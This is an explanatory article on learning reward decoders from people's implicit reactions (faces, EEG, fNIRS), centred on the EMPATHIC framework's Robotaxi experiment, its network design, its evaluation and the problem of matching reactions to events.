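# Learning decoders that map human reactions to reward and transfer them across tasks

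## What it means to learn from a person's reactions

A reaction decoder is a model that uses the recorded reactions of a person watching a machine to estimate how well the machine is doing. Researchers build these decoders so that robots and programs can learn from the frowns, nods and brain responses that people produce anyway, without anyone having to stop and teach. They usually train the decoder on one task, where they know how good each event is, and then use it on another task where nobody has recorded this information.

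In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching a robot arm whose task was to drop aluminium cans into a recycling bin. Suppose the robot drops something else in the bin and the person watching frowns. The frown may mean that the robot chose the wrong object. But the person may dislike the way the arm moved or may have remembered an unpaid bill, and some people frown when they are concentrating. The robot can use the frown only if it has some idea of what this person's frowns tend to follow.

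### Reward, return and policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, here the program that controls the arm. At each time step, the agent is in some state (the positions of the arm and the objects), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that rates that step. Cui and colleagues set the reward at +2 for putting a can in the bin, −1 for putting in anything else, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state.

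Agents do not aim at the next reward alone. They aim at the return, the discounted sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the arm spends two steps reaching and carrying before it drops a can in the bin, the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. If it drops the wrong object instead, the return is −0.81. The difference between reward and return matters for reading faces because a person who frowns as the arm reaches for the wrong object is reacting to a step with a reward of 0 but a low expected return.

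Researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the probabilities of moving from one state to another, R the reward function, d₀ the distribution of starting states, and γ the discount factor. R is difficult because somebody has to specify it. In *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) note that this can require expert knowledge of both the task and its surroundings. The owner of a household robot, for example, has preferences but no ready-made reward function that expresses them.

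### Explicit and implicit feedback

One remedy is to let people score the agent as it works. This is explicit feedback, which a person gives in order to instruct the agent. The standard example is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Knox and Stone told people training a Tetris agent to press "p" after a move they approved of and "n" after one they disapproved of, and to press several times if they felt strongly. From these presses the agent learned a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s, and it then took the action with the highest prediction. The agent did not learn from the game's score. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The methods with the highest final scores eventually cleared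 hundreds of thousands of lines, but they had not begun to improve by that stage.

In TAMER, the trainer presses a key to judge an action as a whole, having already considered where it will lead. The agent therefore maximizes immediate approval instead of total approval over time, so a key press is not quite a reward in the sense above. For decoders too, it is an open question whether a frown is more like a reward or more like this kind of judgment.

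People tire of giving feedback with buttons. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. They found the same drop among their own trainers, whose sessions lasted only fifteen minutes.

Implicit feedback consists of the reactions a person shows without meaning to instruct the agent. The same channel can carry both implicit and explicit feedback. For example, a smile is explicit if the person puts it on for the robot's benefit and implicit if it is spontaneous. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) makes a similar distinction between direct instruction and indirect human reactions. Implicit feedback is attractive because it takes no effort from the person, but Cui and colleagues expected it to carry less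 information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret.

### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues call the task facing the robot Learning from Implicit Human Feedback and define it by the tuple ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩. S, A, T, d₀ and γ are the same as in a Markov decision process. The reward function Rᴴ exists only in the head of the human H, and the agent never sees its values. Instead, the agent sees observations x from the set Xᴴ, such as frames of video of the person's face, which don't arrive in step with its actions. Ξ is the probability of observing x given Rᴴ and what the agent has done so far. The agent must still achieve a high return under Rᴴ.

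The set-up resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, except that what the person wants is hidden, rather than the state of the world. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays fixed, but they allow the person's reaction to the same action to change, because it also depends on what the person has come to expect of the agent.

A single reaction is weak evidence, but evidence from several reactions accumulates. In an invented example, the robot considers two reward functions equally likely: in one, only cans belong in the bin, and in the other, everything does. The person frowns after 40% of bad events and 10% of good ones. If the robot bins something that is not a can and sees a frown, the probability that only cans belong rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it bins another such item and sees a second frown, independent of the first, the probability rises to about 0.94.

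This arithmetic depends on the 40% and the 10%, which are parts of Ξ, and the robot does not start out with them. If it had neither Ξ nor Rᴴ, it could not determine either one from reactions alone. A frown over the wrong object is equally consistent with a world where such objects don't belong in the bin and the person frowns in displeasure, and one where they do belong and the person frowns in approval. More frowns do not settle which is true unless the designer adds an assumption. The designer can either decide beforehand what an expression means or learn its meaning in a situation where the reward is known.

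### The signals and the scores

Most of the work on decoders uses one of three kinds of recording.

A facial action unit is a coded movement of particular facial muscles, such as lowering the brows. Cui and colleagues used the program OpenFace to estimate which units were active in each video frame and how strongly, and they tracked changes in head position and angle to detect nods and shakes.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. When a person perceives an error, EEG shows a brief response, mostly within about half a second, called an error-related potential (ErrP). Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that ErrPs also appear when people watch another person or a machine make an error. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) treats ErrPs as a promising substitute for reward because people produce them involuntarily.

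Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the head to measure slow changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) give its delay as 5 to 7 seconds. They chose it for *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* because it is less affected by movement than other brain recordings and locates brain activity more precisely.

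Researchers judge a decoder by comparing its output with the truth, often using one of two scores. The first, Kendall's τ, measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If three events are worth +6, −1 and −5, and a decoder ranks the best one first but swaps the other two, then two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0. With only three items, one random ranking in six is perfect, so one person's τ means little and the average over many people is more informative.

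The F1 score evaluates decoders that sort moments into classes. Suppose 4 out of 10 moments were bad, and a decoder flags 5 as bad, 3 of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, the share of its flags that were right, and its recall is 3/4, the share of bad moments it caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

Both scores need to be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Santaniello and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.67 for telling good behaviour from bad and 0.46 for telling three grades apart. Chance was 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three, so both results are better than guessing, even though 0.46 looks low on its own. Unbalanced data can also make a score misleading. If nine steps in ten are good, a decoder that always outputs "good" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Santaniello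 and colleagues therefore discarded part of the more common class to balance the data.

### Earlier systems: fixed meanings and instructed faces

The designers of the first systems that learned from faces decided in advance what each expression meant. In 2007 work described by Li and colleagues, Joost Broekens assigned fixed numbers to a person's emotional expressions and added them to the reward that a simulated robot received from its environment. Nine stickers on the face helped the software recognise the expressions. The robot learned faster with the facial feedback than without it.

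In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to classify the facial expression of a person watching a small robot car in a maze as one of eight types. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness all counted as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car still learned its way through the maze, which is less surprising given that the method also learns from the environment's own reward and relies less on the person as training goes on. The car was a demonstration, and the measured comparisons between algorithms used simulated observers, so they did not involve facial expressions.

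A fixed table of meanings can be wrong even when the robot recognizes every expression correctly. When Cui and colleagues annotated their recordings by hand, smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but had no strong connection with either good or bad events. People also smile when they are frustrated. A robot that counted every one of those smiles as +1 would often have learned the wrong thing. The sample was 17 people, mostly computer science students, watching one simple game, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be specific to that setting.

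Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had already let an agent learn what a user's facial expressions meant. The agent had to choose the right grip for an object in a simulation. The user pressed a button that gave a reward of −5 whenever the agent misbehaved, and the agent learned which positions of the brows and mouth tended to come before a press. When every attempt brought a new object, the agent needed 137.4 presses on average over fifteen attempts, compared with 623.6 for an agent that could not see the face. It had learned to keep changing grips until the user looked pleased, then go ahead.

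This is a large reduction, but it came from a single, well-trained user whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible, using simple and repeatable expressions. The agent also based its choices on the user's face and not on the object, so it learned nothing about grips and would perform no better without the user than it did at the start.

Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros by pressing keys to give positive or negative feedback. They told some visitors that happy and sad faces would also count as reward, but the agent received only the key presses because reading faces in real time in a busy museum was too hard. They later trained a neural network to predict whether each press was positive or negative, using video from one second before the press to one second after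 it, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

Accuracy was 0.66 for visitors who had heard nothing about faces and 0.78 for visitors who had heard about them and could also see how their agent ranked against those of their family or friends. Random guessing scored about 0.50. The researchers then retrained the agents with the predicted presses in place of the real ones. In the group whose faces were easiest to read, the agents reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when the yes-or-no predictions were perfect. In the other groups, they did little better than agents trained on random feedback.

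The museum study shows that a model can learn to interpret facial expressions from ordinary people, and that this carries over to some degree to people it was not trained on. It is limited evidence about implicit feedback, for two reasons. The visitors were all teaching, and those who believed their faces counted as feedback exaggerated their expressions, so a model trained on them may do worse with people who are just watching. The network was also given faces only from around a key press, when the person had just reached a judgement about the agent. It was therefore not required to separate reactions to the agent from unrelated expressions, such as a smile at a joke across the room, a difficulty that Li and colleagues raise.

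Both face valuing and the museum study still needed the button, since the button presses labeled each face for the model. A task with known rewards can provide labels without a button. People watch the task, and the score of each event labels their reaction to it. Cui and colleagues used this approach, and they did not ask the observers to teach or to react.

### The argument for transfer

A decoder that works only where the reward is already known is of little practical use. Its value lies in moving to a task where the reward is unknown, and the case for expecting it to survive the move rests on four premises:

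1. People's reactions carry information about reward.
2. A decoder can match a reaction to the event that caused it.
3. The relation between reward and reaction is the same for different people.
4. That relation is also the same in different tasks.

If all four hold, a decoder trained on the reactions of some people watching a taxi game can infer reward from the reactions of other people watching a robot sort cans. They need not hold perfectly. Cui and colleagues expected one decoder to be useful for everybody but thought training for particular users or tasks would work better.

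Some early evidence suggests that reactions are informative. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, found that 97.67% of the errors drew a reaction from the user, typically implicit signals followed by explicit ones. But a decoder also requires that people react differently when things go well, and the smiles in Cui and colleagues' recordings suggest that some common reactions may not differ.

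The earlier face-reading work is weaker evidence than it seems that reactions can be matched to events, because a key press marked the moment that mattered, and an observer who only watches gives no such signal. The museum results are encouraging on differences between people, though everyone in that work was teaching the same game.

The assumption about tasks is the hardest to check. The early work comes closest to testing it in the grasping experiment, where the learned interpretation of facial expressions still worked with objects the agent had never encountered, but the user and the game stayed the same. More data from the training task cannot show whether the assumption holds. A decoder may correctly interpret every frown in a fast driving game, because people frown at crashes there, but misinterpret the frown of someone who is just concentrating on a slow robot arm.

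## Training a decoder on a task whose reward is known

EMPATHIC (Evaluative MaPping for Affective Task-learning via Human Implicit Cues) has two stages, training the decoder and then using it to learn a task. If the decoder cannot tell good events from bad ones on the training task, where the rewards are known, there is no point in trying it on other tasks.

Cui and colleagues leave most of the design open, including what kind of reaction to record, which task statistic to predict, whom to record, which tasks to use, how to motivate the observers and how the agent on the screen should behave. But the decoder may receive only the recording of the person, not the state of the task or the action of the agent. A decoder that also received the game state might learn that driving into a parked car is bad, which would make it more accurate in the game without making it better at reading faces.

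### Where the labels come from

The program that runs the training task can automatically label every time step with its reward, so nobody has to judge what a facial expression means. In *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) number each face image by its time step and list the reward for each step in a separate table. Matching the two gives each image its reward label.

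The alternative is to ask people to rate a robot's actions. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), 40 people sat for a robot photographer that often did the wrong thing. Before each photo, the robot performed four actions, such as telling a joke or turning its camera away from the sitter. Participants later watched videos of their own sessions and rated each action from 1 to 7 for proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment value.

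Self-annotation works for tasks without a reward function, and it can simultaneously record several things that people care about, but it takes up their time and relies on their memory. Participants found it harder to remember what had happened when they rated three photos together than when they rated each photo straight away (3.15 versus 2.08 on a seven-point scale). Those who rated one quality at a time took about 50% longer than those who rated all three qualities before moving to the next action.

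The resulting decoder predicted the proficiency ratings with an average error of 1.16 points, significantly better than guessing the average rating every time. For the other two qualities, it did not significantly beat that guess. Zhang and colleagues also gave their decoder the robot's action as an input, which EMPATHIC does not allow. A robot photographer that turns away from its subject will tend to get a low rating whatever the subject's expression, and the guessing methods in the comparison did not use the action. The result therefore does not show how much of the decoder's accuracy came from the faces.

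### Robotaxi

Cui and colleagues built a driving game called Robotaxi as the training task. The observer sees a yellow bus moving around an 8 by 8 grid. At each time step the bus goes straight, turns left or turns right, and at the edge of the map it has to turn. The reward is +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for every other step. The map starts with two objects of each kind. When the bus moves onto an object, that object disappears and another of the same kind appears elsewhere two steps later. An episode lasts 200 steps.

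While people watch, the bus follows one of three policies and doesn't learn anything. One policy aims for passengers, one for roadblocks and one for parked cars. The program computes each policy by finding the best route as if its target were worth +6. It picks a policy at random at the start and again each time the bus reaches an object. At every step, it also has a 10% chance of picking again. Since it may pick the same policy, the chance of an actual change is about 7% per step.

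Because the driver switches among three policies, the bus usually appears to be heading somewhere, but it occasionally abandons a passenger for a parked car. Observers would have seen hardly any bad events with a competent driver, and would have had nothing to anticipate with one that moved at random. Cui and colleagues included the sudden changes because they guessed that violating people's expectations would produce more reactions. If the bus reached all three kinds of object equally often, there would be two losses for every gain and the total would average zero, since 6 − 1 − 5 = 0.

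Seventeen people each watched three episodes of the game alone in an isolated room while a camera filmed them. The ten men and seven women were 18 to 28 years old, with an average age of 20. Thirteen had studied AI in some technical way but had not worked in it.

### Making observers want what the reward measures

Each stretch of video is labeled with the task's reward, R, but the person reacts according to their own reward function, Rᴴ. The labels are correct only if the two agree. Someone who finds car crashes funny might grin every time the bus hits a parked car. The program would label those grins −5, and the decoder would learn that grinning indicates a negative reward, which is true of this person watching this game but not of most other people.

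Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by tying each observer's pay to the vehicle's performance. Each observer received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of the three episodes. The observer earned $6 for every passenger the vehicle picked up and lost $1 for every roadblock and $5 for every parked car it hit. For example, if the vehicle picked up five passengers and hit three roadblocks and four parked cars, the observer would gain $30 − $3 − $20 = $7, or $3 after the lease. The experimenters added or removed chips after each episode, and at the end the observers exchanged their chips for a gift card of the same value.

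The observers first drove the bus themselves in a practice session that did not count towards their pay, so that their reactions would not change later merely because they were still learning the rules. They also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice affected only the vehicle's appearance, but Cui and colleagues hoped it would make the observers care more about how the vehicle performed. The researchers describe the chips and the choice of vehicle as speculative, and they did not compare observers with and without these incentives.

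The museum study offers some indirect support for giving people a stake in the outcome. Li and colleagues predicted key presses from faces with an accuracy of 0.66 in the control group, 0.70 among trainers who had only been told that their expressions would count, and 0.73 among those who had only seen their agent's ranking. Competition also increased movement across almost the whole face. People seem to become easier to read when they care about the result, even if nobody asks them to be expressive. But these trainers were competing and teaching, and a financial stake in a game people can only watch may work differently.

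Money also can't replace the preferences that people already have. Paying participants to value what the experimenter wants them to value is a standard technique in experimental economics, called induced value. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, objects that participants arrive with their own motives and that payment only adds another, which may interact with the existing ones. An observer of Robotaxi can want the $6 and still enjoy the crashes. The payments probably made R and Rᴴ agree more closely than they otherwise would have, but the experiment didn't measure how closely they agreed.

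The observers had to care about the bus without trying to steer it, so the instructions revealed as little as possible about the camera. They stated that "your reactions to its performance will be recorded for research purposes", but did not mention that a program would learn from the recordings. This makes the recordings much better evidence about implicit feedback than those from the earlier face-reading experiments. They are still not candid, because the observers knew that their reactions were of interest. Some may have reacted more strongly, or more politely, than they would have at home.

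Gneezy discusses whether withholding such information amounts to deception. Many researchers think it does not, as long as the experimenters say nothing false. The choice of vehicle comes closer to deception, because it invited people to believe that they were choosing between better and worse drivers. Cui and colleagues debriefed everyone at the end. There is also a practical risk that participants who suspect a trick will stop believing the other instructions, including those about pay, in which case the incentive would not work on them.

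### Whether people can read the rewards

Before training a network, Cui and colleagues checked whether the recordings contained enough information to infer reward. The six authors took the place of the decoder, and each watched part of one episode from each of the 17 observers, with the observer's face next to a disguised version of the game. The bus appeared as a green circle and the objects as plain coloured blocks, so an author could see the observer wince when the bus reached a blue block but could not tell that the block was a parked car. After each recording, the author ranked the three colours from best to worst.

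The bus pursued all three kinds of object equally often, so its movements revealed little about the colours. Almost all the information about them had to come from the person's face.

Their average values of Kendall's τ were 0.569, 0.294, 0.255, 0.216, 0.098 and −0.176, with a mean of 0.209. With three objects, a τ of 0.209 means ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best author ordered about 78% correctly. Cui and colleagues tested whether each author's 17 scores differed from 0 by more than chance would explain. Because they ran six tests, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083. Only the best author's scores met this threshold, with p = 0.004.

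One success out of six is enough to show that the faces contain information about reward, even if the other viewers could not find it. The test does not establish how much information there is. A network might find cues that people miss, and a more observant person might have done better. The authors were also unusual viewers, since they had designed the game and knew that the three colours stood for one large gain, one small loss and one large loss.

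The low average suggests that these reactions are not easy to read. Most of the people judging them did not do clearly better than chance, even though they had a lifetime's experience of faces and watched whole stretches of an episode rather than single expressions.

The exercise also helped with the design of the network. The authors found seven gestures useful: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two authors then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked when each gesture began and ended, and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. They later compared these marks with the rewards and found that the gestures had much the same distribution around −1 and −5 events. Observers reacted differently to gains and losses, but no single gesture distinguished a small loss from a large one.

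### From video to three classes

The network receives measurements of the face and head instead of raw images. The video runs at 30 frames per second, and for each frame OpenFace detects whether each of 18 facial action units is active and estimates the intensity of 17.

Head position depends on how tall the person is and where the camera stands, so Cui and colleagues subtract a running average of each person's head position and angle from every new measurement, which leaves only the movement. They then apply a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames. This expresses the signal as a sum of regular oscillations and gives the strength of each one. If someone nods twice a second, the up-and-down angle of the head will contain a strong oscillation at that frequency. Shaking the head produces an oscillation in the side-to-side angle instead, while slowly leaning back in a chair produces neither.

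The program then shortens the sequence by max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each measurement in each group of consecutive frames. If the brows come down in only one frame of a group, the lowered brows still appear in the pooled frame, whereas averaging would almost erase them. This matters because some spontaneous expressions last less than half a second.

The input for one event consists of 13 pooled frames, beginning at the event. Each frame contains 35 numbers for the face and 54 for head movement, so the whole input has 1,157 numbers. Two single-layer encoders compress the 455 facial numbers to 64 and the 702 head numbers to 32. The network joins the results and passes them through several more layers, which produce one score for each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

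Cui and colleagues trained the network only on moments when the bus had reached an object, so it has no class for a reward of 0. They could not use the same recordings to train decoders for other task statistics, such as the value of an action.

### The loss

Training consists of adjusting the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. The loss here has three terms:

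L(θ) = −y · log softmax(z) − λ₁ y_bin · log softmax(z_bin) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖₂

θ stands for the weights of the network and z for its three scores. The label y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others, so the expression −y · log softmax(z) is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is 0 if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

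This class term treats all mistakes alike. If the bus has just hit a parked car, mistaking the event for a roadblock is a smaller error than mistaking it for a passenger, but the class term depends only on the probability of "parked car". The sign term, −λ₁ y_bin · log softmax(z_bin), compensates by merging roadblocks and parked cars into one negative class and penalizing predictions with the wrong sign. *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this penalty restores the order of the rewards.

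In an invented example, the true reward is −5, and two networks both give it a probability of 0.3. The first gives 0.5 to −1 and 0.2 to +6, and the second gives 0.2 to −1 and 0.5 to +6. The class term is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, for both. The sign term depends on the total probability of the two negative classes, which is 0.8 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. With λ₁ set to 2, as in the final model, the weighted sign terms are −2 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.45 and −2 ln 0.5 ≈ 1.39. The total loss is therefore about 1.65 for the first network and 2.59 for the second, which gave the correct sign a lower probability.

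The annotation term, λ₂ ‖a − o‖₂, uses the gestures that the two authors marked by hand. It measures the distance between a, the list of marks for the 13 pooled frames (ten for each frame), and o, the network's attempt to reproduce them. Its weight, λ₂, is 1. The network does not need to recognise a nod to predict reward, but training it to reproduce the marks forces its early layers to represent things like nods. This makes it harder for the network to memorise accidental features of the training videos. Memorisation is a risk because the network has around 100,000 adjustable weights and the entire set of recordings contains only 51 episodes. To reduce the risk further, the training procedure switches off a random 63% of the units in the hidden layers at each step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

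The marks are needed only during training. After that, the network works without an annotator, and its gesture predictions can be ignored. The two authors who made the marks did not check how well they agreed. That would be a serious omission if the marks were the final standard of accuracy, but it matters less for a training aid.

### What the parts of the model contribute

To find out which parts of the design were useful, Cui and colleagues ran ablations, training versions of the model with parts removed. One version had no annotation term, one used only facial action units and one used only head movement. They tuned each version separately so that the full model would not have the advantage of more careful tuning. They repeated the training 17 times, once for each observer, and measured the loss on a held-out episode from that observer.

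The full model had the lowest average loss, and its results varied least across observers. The face and head therefore seem to provide partly different information. This agrees with the authors' own experience, since they listed both frowning and nodding as useful gestures.

They also tried an end-to-end network that took in the video images directly instead of using OpenFace. A convolutional network called ResNet-18 extracted features from each image, and an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, combined them over time. Even on the training data, its loss never fell below what it could have achieved by ignoring the video and always predicting the overall frequency of each class.

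Cui and colleagues suggest that the network failed because it was so large that they had to adjust its settings by hand, and perhaps because they had too little data. The first reason fits the failure better. A large network with too little data usually memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, but this network failed to memorise even its training examples. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what the images contain.

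The museum study suggests that reading reactions from images is possible on a larger scale. Li and colleagues trained a similar network, a convolutional one followed by a recurrent one, on about 207,000 key presses from 498 people. They first used facial landmarks to warp every face to a standard frontal shape, so their network did not start from raw video either. For a laboratory with 17 observers, measuring the face with a ready-made tool such as OpenFace is sensible, but the decoder can't use anything missing from those measurements. Eye-rolling, for example, was on the laboratory's list of useful gestures, but the measurements taken from OpenFace did not include the direction of gaze.

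### The held-out result

For the main test, Cui and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen episode from each observer and trained the decoder on the other two. They used half an episode per person to decide when to stop training. They then ran the decoder on the reactions in each of the 17 held-out episodes and used Bayes' rule to combine its outputs into a single most probable ranking of passenger, roadblock and parked car. Because training a network involves randomness, they trained it four times and averaged the results.

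The decoder ranked the rewards significantly better than chance, both with the annotation term (p = 0.0024) and without it (p = 0.0207). The hand-marked gestures are therefore not essential. Marking video frame by frame is slow, so omitting this step makes the procedure easier to repeat with more people. The two p-values do not show how much the annotations help, because each comes from comparing a decoder with random ranking rather than with the other decoder.

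This is good evidence that a network can infer something about reward from the faces of people who are not trying to teach, but the test is easy in several ways.

Most importantly, the decoder was tested on the same 17 observers it had trained on, though in different episodes. It may therefore have learned habits peculiar to them, such as one person's way of pressing their lips together after a crash. Cui and colleagues call these observers "known subjects". Li and colleagues' museum test was stricter in this respect. Decoders that read brain signals have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* reports accuracy only slightly above chance for some participants.

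The task was also the same, with the same objects, rewards and pace. The result therefore supports the premise that reactions carry information about reward, but it is not evidence for or against the premise about different tasks.

Random ranking is also a low standard, because a decoder might beat it without using the faces. The bus probably ran into some kinds of object more often than others by accident. When it was chasing roadblocks, for instance, the program assigned a penalty of 1 to a passenger in its path and 5 to a parked car, so its route was more likely to avoid the car. If passengers were the objects it hit most often throughout, a decoder could learn that +6 was the most common label and then favour the ranking that made the most common object worth +6. It would then score above zero. A comparison with a decoder trained on shuffled faces would have shown how large this effect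 was.

There is some reason to think the effect doesn't explain the whole result. Cui and colleagues also tested the decoder on the episodes that the six authors had watched, after training it on the rest. With a few exceptions, it did well on the observers whom the authors had found easy to read and badly on those they had found difficult. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a decoder that ignored faces. The pattern also suggests that some of the failures come from the recordings rather than the network, since a face that barely moves is hard for both people and programs to read.

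The sample also limits the result. Seventeen observers are enough to detect an effect, but too few to estimate its size precisely or tell whether it differs between groups. The observers were mostly students, and they gave the bus their full attention, whereas few people watch a robot vacuum cleaner that closely. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may work worse for people who are poorly represented in the training data.

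Finally, the decoder only had to classify which of three events had occurred, at moments when one of them certainly had. This simplification is reasonable in Robotaxi, because the agent can detect when it has reached an object even if it has no information about the object's reward. A household robot often has no such marker. Most of its actions have no particular consequence, but its owner's face keeps moving anyway. If the robot runs the decoder on every second of video, the decoder will output probabilities for a large gain, a small loss and a large loss each time, because it has no class for "nothing happened".

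## Matching a reaction to the event that caused it

Suppose an observer of Robotaxi frowns. The bus hit a roadblock half a second ago, drove past a passenger two seconds before that, and is now heading for a parked car. The frown could be a reaction to any of the three.

Knowing how long people usually take to react would help match a reaction to the event that caused it, as would a rule for choosing among several possible causes. The lag of a reaction is the time from the event to the start of the reaction. It is positive when the reaction follows the event, and negative when the person anticipates the event and reacts before it happens. Credit assignment is deciding which event, past or expected, the person is reacting to.

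Even with good information about lags, it can be unclear which event caused a reaction. If everybody frowned between one and two seconds after a mistake, and the bus made two mistakes within half a second, a frown could be a reaction to either one. But if mistakes are a minute apart, it is obvious which one caused a frown, even when lags vary widely.

Whether a reaction counts as delayed or anticipatory depends on what the designer treats as the event. If a bus turns towards a parked car and an observer winces before the crash, the wince anticipates the crash but is a delayed reaction to the turn. EMPATHIC treats the crash as the event because the reward of −5 is given then. In TAMER, where people judge actions, the same wince would be a slightly delayed judgment of the turn.

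### How EMPATHIC chose its window

Cui and colleagues estimated the lags between events and reactions from gestures that two of them had marked by hand. For each kind of gesture, they counted the passengers, roadblocks and parked cars that the bus reached shortly before and after the gesture began. Frowns were associated with negative events and nods with positive ones, and the event counts peaked about 1.47 seconds before the gesture began. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it.

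The early part of this range may include late reactions to a previous event as well as anticipation of the next one. The bus keeps reaching objects, so a frown about one crash can begin just before the next pickup, and counting nearby events can't distinguish this from anticipation.

Cui and colleagues used the range to limit their search for the best window, which runs from k pooled frames before the event to ℓ pooled frames after it. They ran a random search over k, ℓ and the network's other settings, and kept the combination with the lowest average loss. The best combination had k = 0 and ℓ = 12, which gives the window of 13 pooled frames starting at the event.

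People may still have anticipated events. An expression that begins before a crash may last into the window. The head-movement numbers for the first frame also summarise the previous 50 frames of video, or about 1.7 seconds, so they reflect a nod or shake that began before the event. The search may have rejected earlier frames because each one would have added 89 numbers to the input of a network that already had little data, and the extra overfitting outweighed the benefit of the added information.

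The network needs all twelve later frames before it can produce an output, so every prediction is delayed by the same amount. Cui and colleagues don't give the duration of a pooled frame, but if their search required twelve frames to fit into 3.6 seconds, each frame lasts at most about 0.3 seconds and the prediction comes at most about 3.6 seconds after the event. This delay matters little for an agent that is learning what objects are worth, since it can store the event and update its estimate later. But the prediction could easily come too late to stop a robot arm from dropping the wrong object.

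A window that starts from the event also leaves part of the credit problem unsolved. Suppose the bus hits a roadblock and picks up a passenger one second later, and the observer smiles half a second after that. If the smile falls within both windows, the network uses it as evidence about both the roadblock and the passenger. The network can learn that expressions late in the window are weaker evidence, but it doesn't receive the game state, so it has no information about a second event that would explain the smile better.

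### Time-aliasing

Cui and colleagues suspect that their decoders for other task statistics, such as whether an action was optimal, failed because of a problem they call time-aliasing. These statistics have a value at every time step, so neighbouring windows can look almost the same but have different labels.

When a window of 13 pooled frames moves forward by one frame, 12 of the frames stay the same. If the bus makes a good move at one step and a bad move at the next, the network receives two nearly identical recordings of the face, one labeled "optimal" and the other "not optimal". It can fit both labels only by using small differences between the recordings, and most of those differences are noise.

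The training results are consistent with this. The loss on other data began to rise as soon as the training loss began to fall, and it never fell below the loss from always predicting the average label. Time-aliasing is less of a problem for a decoder that handles only passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, because steps with a reward of 0 often separate these events.

The explanation fits the failed decoders for an action's optimality better than those for expected return. Optimality can change abruptly from one step to the next, but expected return rises gradually while the bus drives steadily towards a passenger, so neighbouring windows have similar labels as well as similar faces. Another possible cause, which Cui and colleagues mention, is that they computed these statistics as if the game went on forever, although each episode had a fixed length.

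### Dividing the credit among past actions

Algorithms that learn from key presses work in the opposite direction, starting from the feedback and tracing it back to the action that prompted it. The simplest rule is a fixed delay. The version of TAMER in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), for instance, always matches feedback to the situation two steps earlier. This is adequate if people reliably respond after that delay.

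Knox and Stone allowed the delay to vary. They describe it with a probability density f(x), which is high for common delays and low for rare ones. If a time step began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the credit for that step is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

A step's credit is the probability that the person meant the press for that step. The credits add up to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that each press has exactly one target. They accept that this will sometimes be false, but they expect the effect to be small because the rule already spreads the credit over several recent steps.

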